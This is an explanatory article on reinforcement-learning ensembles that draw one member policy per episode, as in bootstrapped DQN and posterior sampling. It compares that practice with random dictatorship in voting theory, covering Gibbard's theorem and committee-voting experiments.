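# Sampling one member policy per episode as random dictatorship

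## What does it mean to let one policy run a whole episode?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions. The program usually follows a single policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Some systems instead keep several policies and draw one at random at the start of each run of the task. That policy makes every decision until the run ends. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, built a well-known system of this kind to help a program explore while it learned to play Atari games.

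Sampling one member policy per episode has the same structure as random dictatorship, a rule from social choice theory (the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision). Under this rule, the group picks one voter at random and does what that voter wants.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns and makes decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, gives the example of chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Capturing pieces earns no reward, because a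 program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

Many tasks, such as games or trips through a maze, break up into separate runs called episodes. Each episode runs from a starting state to an end state, after which the environment resets and the next episode begins, regardless of how the last one turned out. Episodes can vary in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the chatbot and the user. The reset is a convenient time to swap one policy for another because no plan is half finished.

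The agent's aim is a high return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards in the episode:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Many systems also discount, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth about 0.86. Where the length of the episode is known in advance the factor can simply be 1, and the return is then the plain sum.

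A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. It may be deterministic, putting all the probability on one action. The value of an action under a policy, written Q(s, a), is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a, and follows the policy from then on. The expected return is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A program seldom knows this value and has to estimate it from experience, and in practice people call the estimate a "Q-value" too. Once a program has Q-values, it can easily get a policy from them by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

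An ensemble is a set of policies, called members, for the same task. Members can differ because they learned from different portions of the data or began training from different random initializations. When they disagree, the system could choose an action by averaging their Q-values, counting votes, or picking a member at random and using its action.

### Utility and lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a person who leaves home without an umbrella faces a lottery between getting wet and staying dry with free hands.

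The standard account of how to choose among lotteries gives each outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly the chooser prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

summed over the outcomes o, and the advice is to pick the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the umbrella case through. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and being dry and unencumbered has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5, and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The umbrella comes along.

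If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference would be the same, but the advice would flip, because taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Choosing among lotteries therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. The unit and the zero point don't matter, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the advice unchanged. This makes utilities hard to compare across choosers. If Alice's utilities express only her preferences and Bob's only his, a 10 on her scale need not equal a 10 on his.

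Murphy points out that maximising the expected sum of rewards is a case of maximising expected utility, where the utility is the return. Sutton and Barto's chapter states a broader "reward hypothesis" that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility theory, calls the theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality (roughly, choosing good means to one's ends) but sets out four challenges to it: infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

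### A corridor with two exits

In this example, an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor of 21 cells, numbered from −10 at the left end to +10 at the right. Each end has an exit, and the agent can only step left or right. The episode ends after 10 steps, exactly the distance to either exit, so the agent reaches an exit only if every step goes in the same direction.

The ensemble has two members. Member L steps left in every cell, and member R steps right in every cell. Each has a table of Q-values. L's table predicts a reward of 1 at the left exit and 0 everywhere else, while R's predicts a reward of 1 at the right exit and 0 everywhere else. Either or both predictions may be wrong while the program is still learning what rewards the exits actually give.

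At the start, L's Q-value for a step left is 1, because nine more steps left will reach the exit. Its Q-value for a step right is 0, because the left exit is 11 cells away from cell +1 and only nine steps remain. For R the values are reversed. Strictly speaking, the state here has to include the number of steps left as well as the cell. An agent in cell −3 can still reach the left exit with seven steps left, but not with five. This follows the general requirement in Sutton and Barto's chapter that a state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

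Corridors like this are common examples in the literature. Osband and colleagues use a chain from −3 to +3 and allow the learner three steps, with a small known reward at the left end and an unknown one at the right. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a chain from −N to N in which only one end gives a reward, and the learner does not know which. Thompson sampling means drawing one hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acting as if it were true.

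Under per-episode sampling, the system draws L or R at random once, while the agent is still in cell 0. If it draws L, the agent walks to −1, then −2, and so on, reaching the left exit on the tenth step. R has no influence on that episode. The environment then resets, and the system draws again. After many episodes, the record contains only complete walks to the left exit and complete walks to the right exit.

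Under per-step redrawing, the system uses the same two members with the same fixed weights, but it draws independently before every step. If it draws L for the first step and R for the second, the agent is back in cell 0 with eight steps left, which is too few to reach either exit. The agent reaches an exit only if the system draws the same member all ten times. Otherwise it is still in the interior when its steps run out.

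Both procedures choose the first step the same way, with one draw from the same members using the same weights. From the second step on, per-episode sampling keeps the member already drawn, while per-step redrawing draws again at every step. Under redrawing, each step is one that L or R would have taken, but the whole walk is usually one that neither would ever make.

### Before the draw and after it

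Whether a lottery treats its participants well depends on whether one judges it before the draw (ex ante), typically by each participant's expected utility, or after the draw (ex post), by the outcome.

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, show the difference between ex ante and ex post fairness with two people who want the same indivisible item. One of them must go without, but a coin toss gives each an equal chance, so the procedure is fair ex ante. They then add a second item of equal value. A coin toss in which the winner takes both items is just as fair ex ante, but the result is hard to defend ex post because each person could have received one item.

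The corridor resembles the case with one item. Ten steps are enough to reach only one exit, so no walk can give both members what they expect. If the system draws L, the episode is worth nothing by R's Q-values, and one member or the other has to take that loss. But if the agent had thirty steps and could keep walking after touching an exit, it could visit both ends, taking ten steps to the left exit and twenty back to the right one. Drawing one member and going only to that member's exit would still treat both equally before the draw, but it would miss an outcome that served both.

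Papers define the two terms slightly differently. In *On picking sequences for chores* (2022), ex-post fairness concerns the final allocation, however it came about, and ex-ante fairness concerns the whole range of allocations the procedure might have produced. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) ties ex-ante fairness to expected utilities and sets a stricter ex-post standard, which every outcome the lottery could produce must meet, not only the one that came up. The paper proves that if a randomised procedure guarantees some minimum level of fairness in every possible outcome, then some non-random procedure guarantees the same minimum. The proof covers a setting in which goods are handed out one at a time as they arrive and the order of arrival does not react to the procedure's draws. The theorem is about dividing goods and does not automatically carry over to policies, but the corridor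 behaves similarly. Changing the weights of the draw changes how often R loses, but does not help R in an episode that L runs.

Dividing control within each episode does not make per-step redrawing fairer, either. L and R may well each direct five of the ten steps, which returns the agent to cell 0 and makes the episode worth nothing by either member's Q-values.

### The draw as a vote

Chourasia and Singla (2019), in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory*, treat the members as voters, the actions as candidates and the Q-values as ballots. Drawing one member and taking its best action then amounts to drawing one ballot and electing its top candidate. They note that the timing differs, because a voting lottery draws a new ballot for every election, whereas per-episode sampling keeps the same one through many decisions. The comparison fits better if the whole episode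 counts as a single election. Either way, the strength of a preference has no effect on the draw. If L expected a reward of 100 at its exit instead of 1, its chance of running the episode would stay the same. One advantage is that the system doesn't have to compare L's scale with R's.

What behaviour does sampling one policy per episode produce, and which properties does it share with the voting rule? How much performance does it lose, given that a system that picks its policy at random will sometimes follow a worse policy than the best one it has?

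The remaining question is whether L, R and the draw together make up one agent. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, but they add that we can draw the boundary in different places for different purposes. We can see the lottery as part of L's environment, like the weather in the umbrella example, or, from outside the corridor, as part of a single walker that goes left on some days and right on others. Both descriptions fit the same ten steps, so choosing between them requires some account of what makes something a single agent.

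## How does bootstrapped DQN draw a head, and why does it keep it?

The practice of drawing one policy and keeping it for an episode grew out of Thompson sampling (1933). Bootstrapped DQN adapts the idea to neural networks. Its members are heads, which are separate output branches on one network that each produce their own Q-values.

### Thompson sampling, from single pulls to whole episodes

Thompson sampling began with what is now called the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. A learner pulls one arm, gets a reward and pulls again. No pull affects the rewards from later pulls. The goal is to find the best arm without wasting many pulls on the others.

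Suppose each arm pays 1 or 0, and the learner starts by treating every payout rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Arm A has paid on 6 of 10 pulls. Arm B has had one pull, which paid nothing. Bayes' rule turns these records into a posterior for each arm, an updated distribution of belief about its payout rate. A's posterior is Beta(7, 5), centred near 0.58. B's is Beta(1, 2), which leans towards 0 but is still wide. Thompson sampling draws one payout rate from each posterior and pulls the arm with the higher draw, so it pulls B about 19% of the time. If B's next pull also pays nothing, that chance falls to about 10%. A learner that always pulled the arm with the better average so far would never go back to B, because B's average is 0 and A's will always be above 0.

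The chance of pulling each arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best arm. Osband and Van Roy (2015) note in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* that the method is also called "probability matching".

In a bandit, drawing a new hypothesis before every pull does no harm, since each pull is a complete task. In a task with many steps, a hypothesis has to describe where each action leads and what reward it gives throughout the environment. *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) proposed keeping a posterior over such hypotheses, sampling one, and computing the best policy for it. Strens used a different hypothesis for each trial, which is already per-episode sampling.

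For some years this was a heuristic without a guarantee. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and proved a bound on its losses. The algorithm is a short loop:

1. Start with a prior, a probability for each environment the learner might be in.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one environment from the current posterior.
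3. Compute the policy that would be optimal if the drawn environment were the real one.
4. Follow that policy until the episode ends.
5. Update the posterior with everything the episode revealed, and return to step 2.

The bound concerns regret, the gap between the reward that the best policy would have earned on average and the reward that the learner's policies earn. After T steps, PSRL's expected regret is at most of order

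τ S √(A T)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Four times as many steps only double the bound, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The result holds for any prior, but it is an average over the environments that the prior describes, so an unlucky environment could cost more.

The proof turns on one observation. At the start of an episode, given everything seen so far, the real environment and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. The best achievable value is therefore the same in both, on average. Write μ for the policy that is optimal in the drawn environment. The expected regret of the episode then becomes

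E[ value of μ in the drawn environment − value of μ in the real one ]

which is the amount by which the drawn hypothesis oversells its own policy. Both terms concern the policy that the learner actually runs. If the hypothesis promises too much, the episode passes through the states where it is wrong, and the data correct the posterior. If it promises about the right amount, there is little regret to worry about. The derivation needs the learner to follow μ to the end, because the second term is the value of the complete policy. A learner that swapped policies halfway would earn some other amount.

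Osband and colleagues also tested PSRL in 2013 on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left always works and earns a small reward at the end, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in 20-step episodes, PSRL's total regret was about 69, compared with 1,260 for UCRL2. UCRL2 has a similar guarantee but explores by "optimism", which means assuming that poorly understood actions have the highest value consistent with the data. On randomly generated environments the ratio was smaller, with regret of roughly 10,400 for PSRL and 59,200 for UCRL2.

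Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the unmodified loop's regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the prior. How well the loop performs had been an open question until this year. Their bound for K episodes of H steps is of order √(SAH³K), plus a term that grows logarithmically with K. The 2013 bound is S√(AH³K) in the same symbols, so the new leading term is ten times smaller for a task with 100 states. The rate is optimal for tasks whose rules may change from one step of the episode to the next. The theorem assumes that the learner can sample exactly from its posterior and solve the sampled environment exactly.

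### From environments to heads

Neither assumption is realistic for an Atari game, where the state is a stack of screen images. Bootstrapped DQN (Osband et al., 2016) therefore drops the model of the environment and draws a set of Q-values directly. It builds on DQN (deep Q-network), in which a neural network takes in a game's recent frames and outputs a Q-value for each possible action. DQN explores by the "ε-greedy" rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise.

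Bootstrapped DQN splits the end of this network into K heads. The early layers, which pick out visual features, are common to all the heads. Above them, each head has two layers of its own and produces its own Q-values. The program then runs as follows:

1. When an episode begins, it draws one head, with the same chance for every head.
2. At every step of the episode, it takes the action to which the drawn head gives the highest Q-value.
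3. It stores each step (the state, the action, the reward and the next state) in a common memory, along with a mask, a row of K zeros and ones that marks which heads may learn from that step.
4. At regular intervals it pulls a batch of old steps from the memory and trains every head whose mask allows it, regardless of which head was in charge at the time.

Training moves a head's Q-value for a stored step towards a target,

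r + γ max Q′(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and Q′ an older, frozen copy of the same head. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. (The actual system uses a refinement, Double DQN, in which the current head picks a′ and the frozen copy scores it.) DQN has one such frozen copy, or target network. In bootstrapped DQN every head has its own, so a high estimate for some distant state feeds back only into the earlier estimates of the same head. With a common target, the heads would drift towards agreement. With separate ones, small differences at the start can grow during training.

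Each head always has the same chance of running the next episode, however poor its record. Learning changes only what the heads would do if drawn. If seven of ten heads rate the right exit of the corridor above the left one, the agent goes right in 70% of episodes, and that share moves towards 0% or 100% as evidence accumulates. A uniform draw over heads can therefore imitate Thompson sampling, provided that the spread of their value estimates fairly reflects the uncertainty.

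The bootstrap is meant to supply that spread. In statistics, bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty of an estimate by resampling the data many times with replacement, redoing the estimate each time, and measuring how much the results vary. The masks approximate this with little computation. If each mask entry is 1 with probability one half, each head trains on its own random half of the experience.

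However, resampling alone can stop a learner from exploring, as Osband and Van Roy had shown a year earlier with a two-armed bandit. One arm always pays 0.01. The other pays 1 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing, so on average it pays twice as much. After one pull of each, there is a 98% chance that the recorded rewards are 0.01 and 0. Every resample then gives the same values, so the learner pulls the inferior arm for ever. In their simulations, adding one invented observation per arm, with a random value between 0 and 1, was enough to restore exploration. The invented data act as a prior. For arms that pay 0 or 1, they proved that one form of bootstrap with suitable invented data matches Thompson sampling exactly.

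Bootstrapped DQN relies on random initial weights, rather than invented data, to make the heads disagree about what they have not yet seen. Osband and colleagues found this sufficient in their tests but warned that it would not work in every situation. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes a more robust source of disagreement. Each member gets a second network with fixed random weights, and its Q-value is the sum of the two networks' outputs. The trainable network learns to cancel the random one where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere the random part remains and the members keep disagreeing. The paper leaves open which kinds of prior function suit deep reinforcement learning.

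### Deep exploration

A learner explores deeply when it directs its exploration over several steps, taking actions that bring no immediate reward or information in order to reach a place where a later action will bring one or the other. In the corridor from the previous section, an agent that has never seen the right exit learns about that exit's reward only on its tenth step to the right. An ε-greedy agent whose Q-values favour the left exit will occasionally take a random step right, then turn back.

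A head can learn to favour the long trip even if its initial weights don't. Osband and colleagues point out that in a long chain, random weights are exponentially unlikely to prescribe "right" in every state. Suppose the agent has reached cell +4 but has never stepped right from there. The heads' estimates for the untried step differ because their initial weights differ, and one head's estimate happens to be high. Training raises that head's value for reaching +4, then for reaching +3, and so on back to the start, because each target contains the head's own estimate for the next state. Eventually its best action in cell 0 is a step right. When the lottery draws that head, the agent walks to +4 and takes the untried step. If the step leads nowhere good, the head's estimate drops and the head stops favouring the trip.

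The program keeps the same head for the whole episode because the high estimate belongs to that head and concerns a state several steps from the start. If another head takes over on the way, the agent may never reach that state to test the estimate. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains why such trips tend to lead to useful places. The more uncertain an action's value is, the more its sampled value varies, so poorly understood actions have the highest sampled value in some draws.

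### The chain experiment

Osband and colleagues tested the argument on chains of N states. The agent starts in the second state from the left, and each episode lasts N + 9 steps. One mildly successful strategy is easy to find, but the best policy is to go right at every step, which earns a total of 10 per episode. They ran each method for 2,000 episodes on each of three random seeds and counted the chain as learned once the agent had earned the full reward in 100 episodes.

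For comparison, they plotted a lower bound on the expected number of episodes that any shallow exploration strategy needs:

99 + 2^(N−11)

For a chain of 20 states this is 611 episodes. For 22 states it is 2,147, which is more than the experiment allowed, and for 30 states it is over half a million.

Bootstrapped DQN was the only method whose learning time grew slowly as the chain got longer. A variant called Thompson DQN, which has the same heads and training but draws a new head at every step instead of every episode, failed to explore deeply. Since nothing else differed, this is direct evidence that keeping the head matters and that a varied set of heads is not enough.

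Another variant, Ensemble DQN, took whichever action most heads ranked first. It failed too, although a vote doesn't flip back and forth the way a redrawn head does. Voting suppresses minorities. If one head in ten gives a high value to the far end of the chain, it loses every vote nine to one and the agent never goes there. Under the lottery, that head runs about one episode in ten, and one visit can be enough for all the others to learn what is there.

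The chains are toy problems that Osband and colleagues designed to require deep exploration, and these runs used only three seeds. The heads also shared no layers, unlike in the Atari version. When the researchers changed how the program encoded its position, two of ten seeds failed to learn within the 2,000 episodes. But the method also coped with a noisier chain, in which a step right succeeded only half the time. It did about as well there as PSRL, even though only PSRL received an exact list of the states.

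### The Atari results of 2016

The larger test covered 49 Atari games with ten heads, for 200 million frames per game. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average. Its best scores were roughly similar to DQN's overall, with large differences in both directions. It scored 855 to DQN's 437 in Breakout, but 9,083 to DQN's 19,184 in Seaquest. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for sparse rewards, it reached the first key after 20 million frames but failed to learn from that success. DQN got no reward in that game in 200 million frames.

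These numbers are a decade old. Osband and colleagues compared their system with DQN and left out several newer improvements, which they regarded as compatible with their own. The set-up also makes it hard to say how much drawing a head at random contributed to the results.

The Atari version did no bootstrapping. Masks slow training down, and trials with different masking rates gave similar scores, so the researchers let every head learn from every step. The heads stayed different anyway, probably because they had different initial weights and separate target networks. Training also used ε-greedy noise, with ε falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps. For the reported scores, the program took a majority vote of the heads.

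The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Ten heads send ten training signals into the shared layers, which effectively raises those layers' learning rate. The main version divides the signals by ten to compensate. DQN scored 0.35 on a measure of reward over the first 20 million frames, averaged over 14 games. The main version scored 0.41, and a version without the division scored 0.62. Much of the early speed of the version without the division therefore has little to do with which head chose the actions.

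### What a head loses by learning from the others

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten members on 55 Atari games, with five seeds per game, and on four simulated robot tasks, with 30 seeds each. The Atari ensembles used bootstrapped DQN without shared layers. During training, a single member chose the actions for each episode. Afterwards, they scored every ensemble both by combining its members (a majority vote in Atari, an average of the actions in the robot tasks) and by drawing one member at random for each test episode.

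The drawn members did worse than a single ordinary agent with the same amount of data and network capacity in most of the Atari games and in three of the four robot tasks. Combining the members improved performance greatly, and in many tasks made up the whole loss. But in most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, a member drawn at random did significantly worse than that agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the benefit in those games comes mainly from voting, which has little to do with exploration. The scores that researchers usually report for such ensembles had not shown how poorly the individual members did.

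Their explanation starts with which member generates the data. With ten members, each generates about a tenth of the experience but learns from all of it. If a member overrates an action, the surest way to expose the error is to let that member act on it. But in nine episodes out of ten, another member makes the decisions, and it may never take that action.

To test this, Lin and colleagues trained agents in pairs. An active agent ran 90% of the episodes and a passive one ran the remaining 10%. Both learned from the same batches drawn from a shared memory, so they differed only in how much of the data each had produced. The passive agent did much worse than the active one, by about as much as the ensemble members fell short of a single agent, and the two gaps were correlated across games. This is good evidence that learning from others' episodes is enough to cause the shortfall.

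It does not show that varied data are bad, since ensemble members outscored the passive agent even though their training data came from an even more mixed set of policies. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the wider coverage helps a good deal and that the learning difficulty hides the benefit.

The obvious remedies for the problem have drawbacks. A larger memory helped in some of the robot tasks but not consistently in Atari. Using fewer members, or having them share more layers, improved the individual members but made them more alike, which reduced the advantage of voting. The original Atari system, whose members shared layers, would therefore have suffered less from the problem than the fully separate networks in the main 2024 experiments. The robot experiments used a smaller memory than usual by default to make the effect easier to see.

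Lin and colleagues' own remedy is Cross-Ensemble Representation Learning. Each member's network has extra outputs for learning the other members' Q-values alongside its own, but the member acts only on its own. The extra task is meant to give the network better internal features, so that it can learn more from data it did not produce. In the Atari version, this adds at most 5% more parameters. On the robot task Humanoid, with the smaller memory, the method cut the gap between a drawn member and a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. It also gave the best combined scores in both domains. But it needs separate networks to keep the members diverse, which may be impractical for very large models.

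### Ensembles and language models since 2025

Drawing one member is now one of many ways to use an ensemble in deep reinforcement learning. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, lists bootstrapped DQN under "random selection", beside methods that combine members by majority vote or by taking the mean or minimum of their Q-values. *Quantile of Means* (2026) presents a method that acts on a fixed quantile of the ensemble's Q-values instead of drawing a member, and proves optimal regret bounds for it. At least in the setting of that proof, an ensemble doesn't need a random dictator to explore with a guarantee.

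A problem similar to the curse of diversity also occurs in training at much larger scale. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training in which several policies collect data at once across tens of thousands of parallel environments. Policies that differ too much from one another can reduce the quality of exploration or destabilise training. The paper's method penalises the distance between policies and beat strong baselines on several tasks, including difficult manipulation with robot hands.

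*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) implements posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) with three language models. The first generates one plausible hypothesis from a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. The second acts for a whole episode as if that hypothesis were true. The third revises the summary when the episode is over. In the word game Wordle, a hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden word, and an episode is one guess, entered letter by letter. Committing to one candidate helps because an agent that switched candidates between letters would usually spell something that matched neither.

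The agent beat three other designs for language-model agents at Wordle and at finding a three-digit combination, though none of its prompts told the models to explore. The models had trouble drawing at random. In a bandit with five arms, the sampling model often simply chose the arm with the best record, and it needed a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, before it behaved like Thompson sampling. The agent also had trouble planning. On a three-state version of RiverSwim, it failed with GPT-4o and matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini, but it struggled again on a longer river. The improvement between these two models, both from 2024, suggests that the models limited the agent more than the algorithm did. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents PSRL as one of its templates for building such agents.

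In *Prompt Driven Exploration*, Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) vary the prompt instead of the head. Their policy is a single model that controls a robot according to a written instruction. The system samples a wording of the instruction at the start of each attempt and keeps it to the end, which they liken to posterior sampling. A second model generates new wordings from recordings of failed attempts. One policy kept grasping a nearby mug when told to "close the microwave", but with no further training it closed the door on some attempts when told to "push on the microwave door until it shuts". On three tasks with a real robot arm, average success after 128 training attempts per task was more than twice that of a baseline that explored by adding randomness to individual actions.

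In one of their comparisons, a baseline added random noise to the policy's weights and held it fixed for the whole attempt. This baseline was just as committed as their method, but its average success was lower. In another, random rewordings made without looking at the failures did about as well as noise in the actions. Keeping one policy for an episode therefore allows time to test a good hypothesis but doesn't supply one. The gains on language tasks were also modest. In competitive programming, the method learned faster at first but finished slightly behind the standard one, and in mathematics the two finished level.

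As training succeeds, the system uses the original instruction more often, and at test time the policy receives only that instruction. The Atari version of bootstrapped DQN likewise drew heads to gather experience, but used a vote among them when it was scored. In both systems, the designers used the draw for learning and dropped it when they wanted the best performance.

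## Which voting rule is this?

Bootstrapped DQN samples one member per episode, an approach that comes from Thompson sampling. Voting theorists began studying the same kind of draw in the 1970s because they wanted a rule under which nobody gains by lying on a ballot.

### Random dictatorship and its serial version

Suppose several voters each rank the same options from best to worst, without ties. A random dictatorship assigns voter i a fixed weight wᵢ. The weights are never negative, they add up to 1, and they do not depend on the ballots. The probability of option x is then

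P(x) = Σ wᵢ, summed over the voters i who rank x first

which is the definition that Chatterji and Zeng (2019), in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, use. With equal weights, an option's chance is simply its share of first places. In an example from Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, three voters rank a over b over c, and two rank b over c over a. Option a wins with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5. Nothing below first place on any ballot makes a difference. Bootstrapped DQN uses equal weights.

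Random dictatorship needs a further rule when a voter's top options tie. Random serial dictatorship draws an order of voters instead of a single voter. The first voter keeps every option it ranks joint best, the next keeps the best of what remains, and so on. Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section has thirty steps, and each exit gives its reward only once. Member L, which predicts a reward only at the left exit, is indifferent among all the walks that reach that exit. If L comes first and R second, R narrows L's set to the walks that also reach the right exit, so the agent visits both ends.

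A bootstrapped learner has no second dictator to break ties. When the drawn head rates two actions equally, the program picks one arbitrarily, even if every other head rates the same one higher. Serial dictatorship avoids this inefficiency, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties satisfies both strategyproofness and a stricter kind of efficiency, which compares whole lotteries instead of single outcomes.

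### Why nobody gains by lying

Consider a voter with weight w who names x as the favourite. That voter's expected utility is

w × U(x) + a remainder that depends only on the other ballots

The voter controls only U(x), and naming their true favourite makes it as large as possible. Naming any other option changes nothing if another ballot is drawn, and produces a worse result for the voter if theirs is drawn. Under plurality voting, by contrast, a voter whose favourite cannot win can do better by naming a second choice.

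A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others do and whatever utilities lie behind the true ranking. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, worked out what every such rule must look like. A corollary, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, singles out random dictatorship under these conditions:

- There are at least three options.
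- Voters may submit any ranking without ties.
- The rule is strategyproof.
- The rule is ex post efficient, meaning that an option has no chance of winning if every voter ranks some other option above it.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is a random dictatorship with some fixed set of weights. The last condition can be weakened to unanimity, which requires that an option everybody ranks first is certain to win. Lederer (2025) points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the weights have to be equal if the rule must also treat all voters alike.

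The corollary follows quickly from Gibbard's main theorem, which says that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot has any effect and schemes in which only two particular options can win. For example, picking two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of two-option schemes, so it is strategyproof. But it can elect one of the two when every voter prefers a third option to both. Ex post efficiency therefore rules it out, along with every other mixture that contains a two-option scheme.

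That leaves the one-voter schemes. Suppose the one voter ranks x above y. If everyone else did too, efficiency would give y no chance of winning. The scheme ignores the other ballots, so y has no chance however the others vote. The same applies to every option the voter ranks below their favourite, so the favourite always wins.

Gibbard thought this result was bad news. He listed drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive" examples, and he proved that any strategyproof rule that is ex ante efficient must have one fixed dictator. Brandt reads the result more favourably, because a lottery with equal weights spreads power evenly among the voters, unlike a fixed dictatorship.

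The theorem depends heavily on the phrase "whatever utilities". Lederer studies a variant that elects an option outright if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot. It is strategyproof among voters whose gap in utility between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and last. But if voters are nearly indifferent between their top two options, no ex post efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee an option a probability of winning much above its share of first places.

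Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed the lottery for electing legislatures, as a thought experiment about the representation of minorities. Each district draws one ballot, so a candidate with 60% of the vote has a 60% chance of winning the seat. Across many districts, each group's share of the seats comes close to its share of the votes. Amar rejected the method for votes on individual bills because the losers could resubmit a bill the next day and a new draw might reverse the result, which would make policy inconsistent. Elections avoid this problem because they are held at fixed intervals.

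An episode is a little like a term of office, since a new policy is drawn only when it ends. But Amar rejected the lottery for choosing a governor, because one person cannot be a cross-section of the public and an eccentric could paralyse the state. The drawn policy is closer to a governor than to one legislator among fifty, because no other policy balances it during the episode and proportionality appears only over many episodes.

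### Heads as voters, actions as candidates

Chourasia and Singla start from committee voting, in which voters elect a set of winners. In each state the heads vote on the available actions, with their Q-values as ballots. A scoring function measures how well a set of actions satisfies each head, and the program selects the set with the highest total score.

When the set contains a single action, familiar algorithms are special cases. Giving one point to each head's top action produces majority voting. Scoring actions by their rank produces rank voting, and adding up the Q-values is equivalent to averaging them. For the lottery, the score is the head's Q-value multiplied by a mask, which is 1 for one randomly drawn head and 0 for all the others. The total equals the drawn head's Q-value, so the action with the highest Q-value under that head wins.

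Chourasia and Singla show in Proposition 3 that if the mask stays fixed until the episode ends, the rule chooses exactly the actions that bootstrapped Q-learning would. The proof only substitutes one definition into another, so it establishes that the two procedures are equivalent, but not how well they perform.

Chourasia and Singla ran experiments on four grid-world puzzles, in which an agent that sees only part of the map has to get through several rooms or find the right key. The agent earns a reward only if it completes the task, and the reward is larger if it finishes sooner. They trained a ten-head agent under each rule for 2 million steps on each of 48 seeds, each with a different random map. The scores below are the peak of the smoothed reward, averaged over the seeds.

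| Puzzle | Averaging | Majority | Lottery | First-choice committee | Chamberlin–Courant committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MultiRoom | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| KeyCorridor | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The lottery beat averaging in all four puzzles and clearly beat majority voting in three. The two committee rules, which Chourasia and Singla adapted from existing voting methods that favour diversity, matched or beat the lottery in every puzzle. Both elect a committee of several actions and then pick one at random. The first-choice rule (single non-transferable voting) counts the heads whose favourite action is in the committee. The Chamberlin–Courant rule scores each head by the committee action it ranks highest. Both rules add actions to the committee until the total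 passes a threshold.

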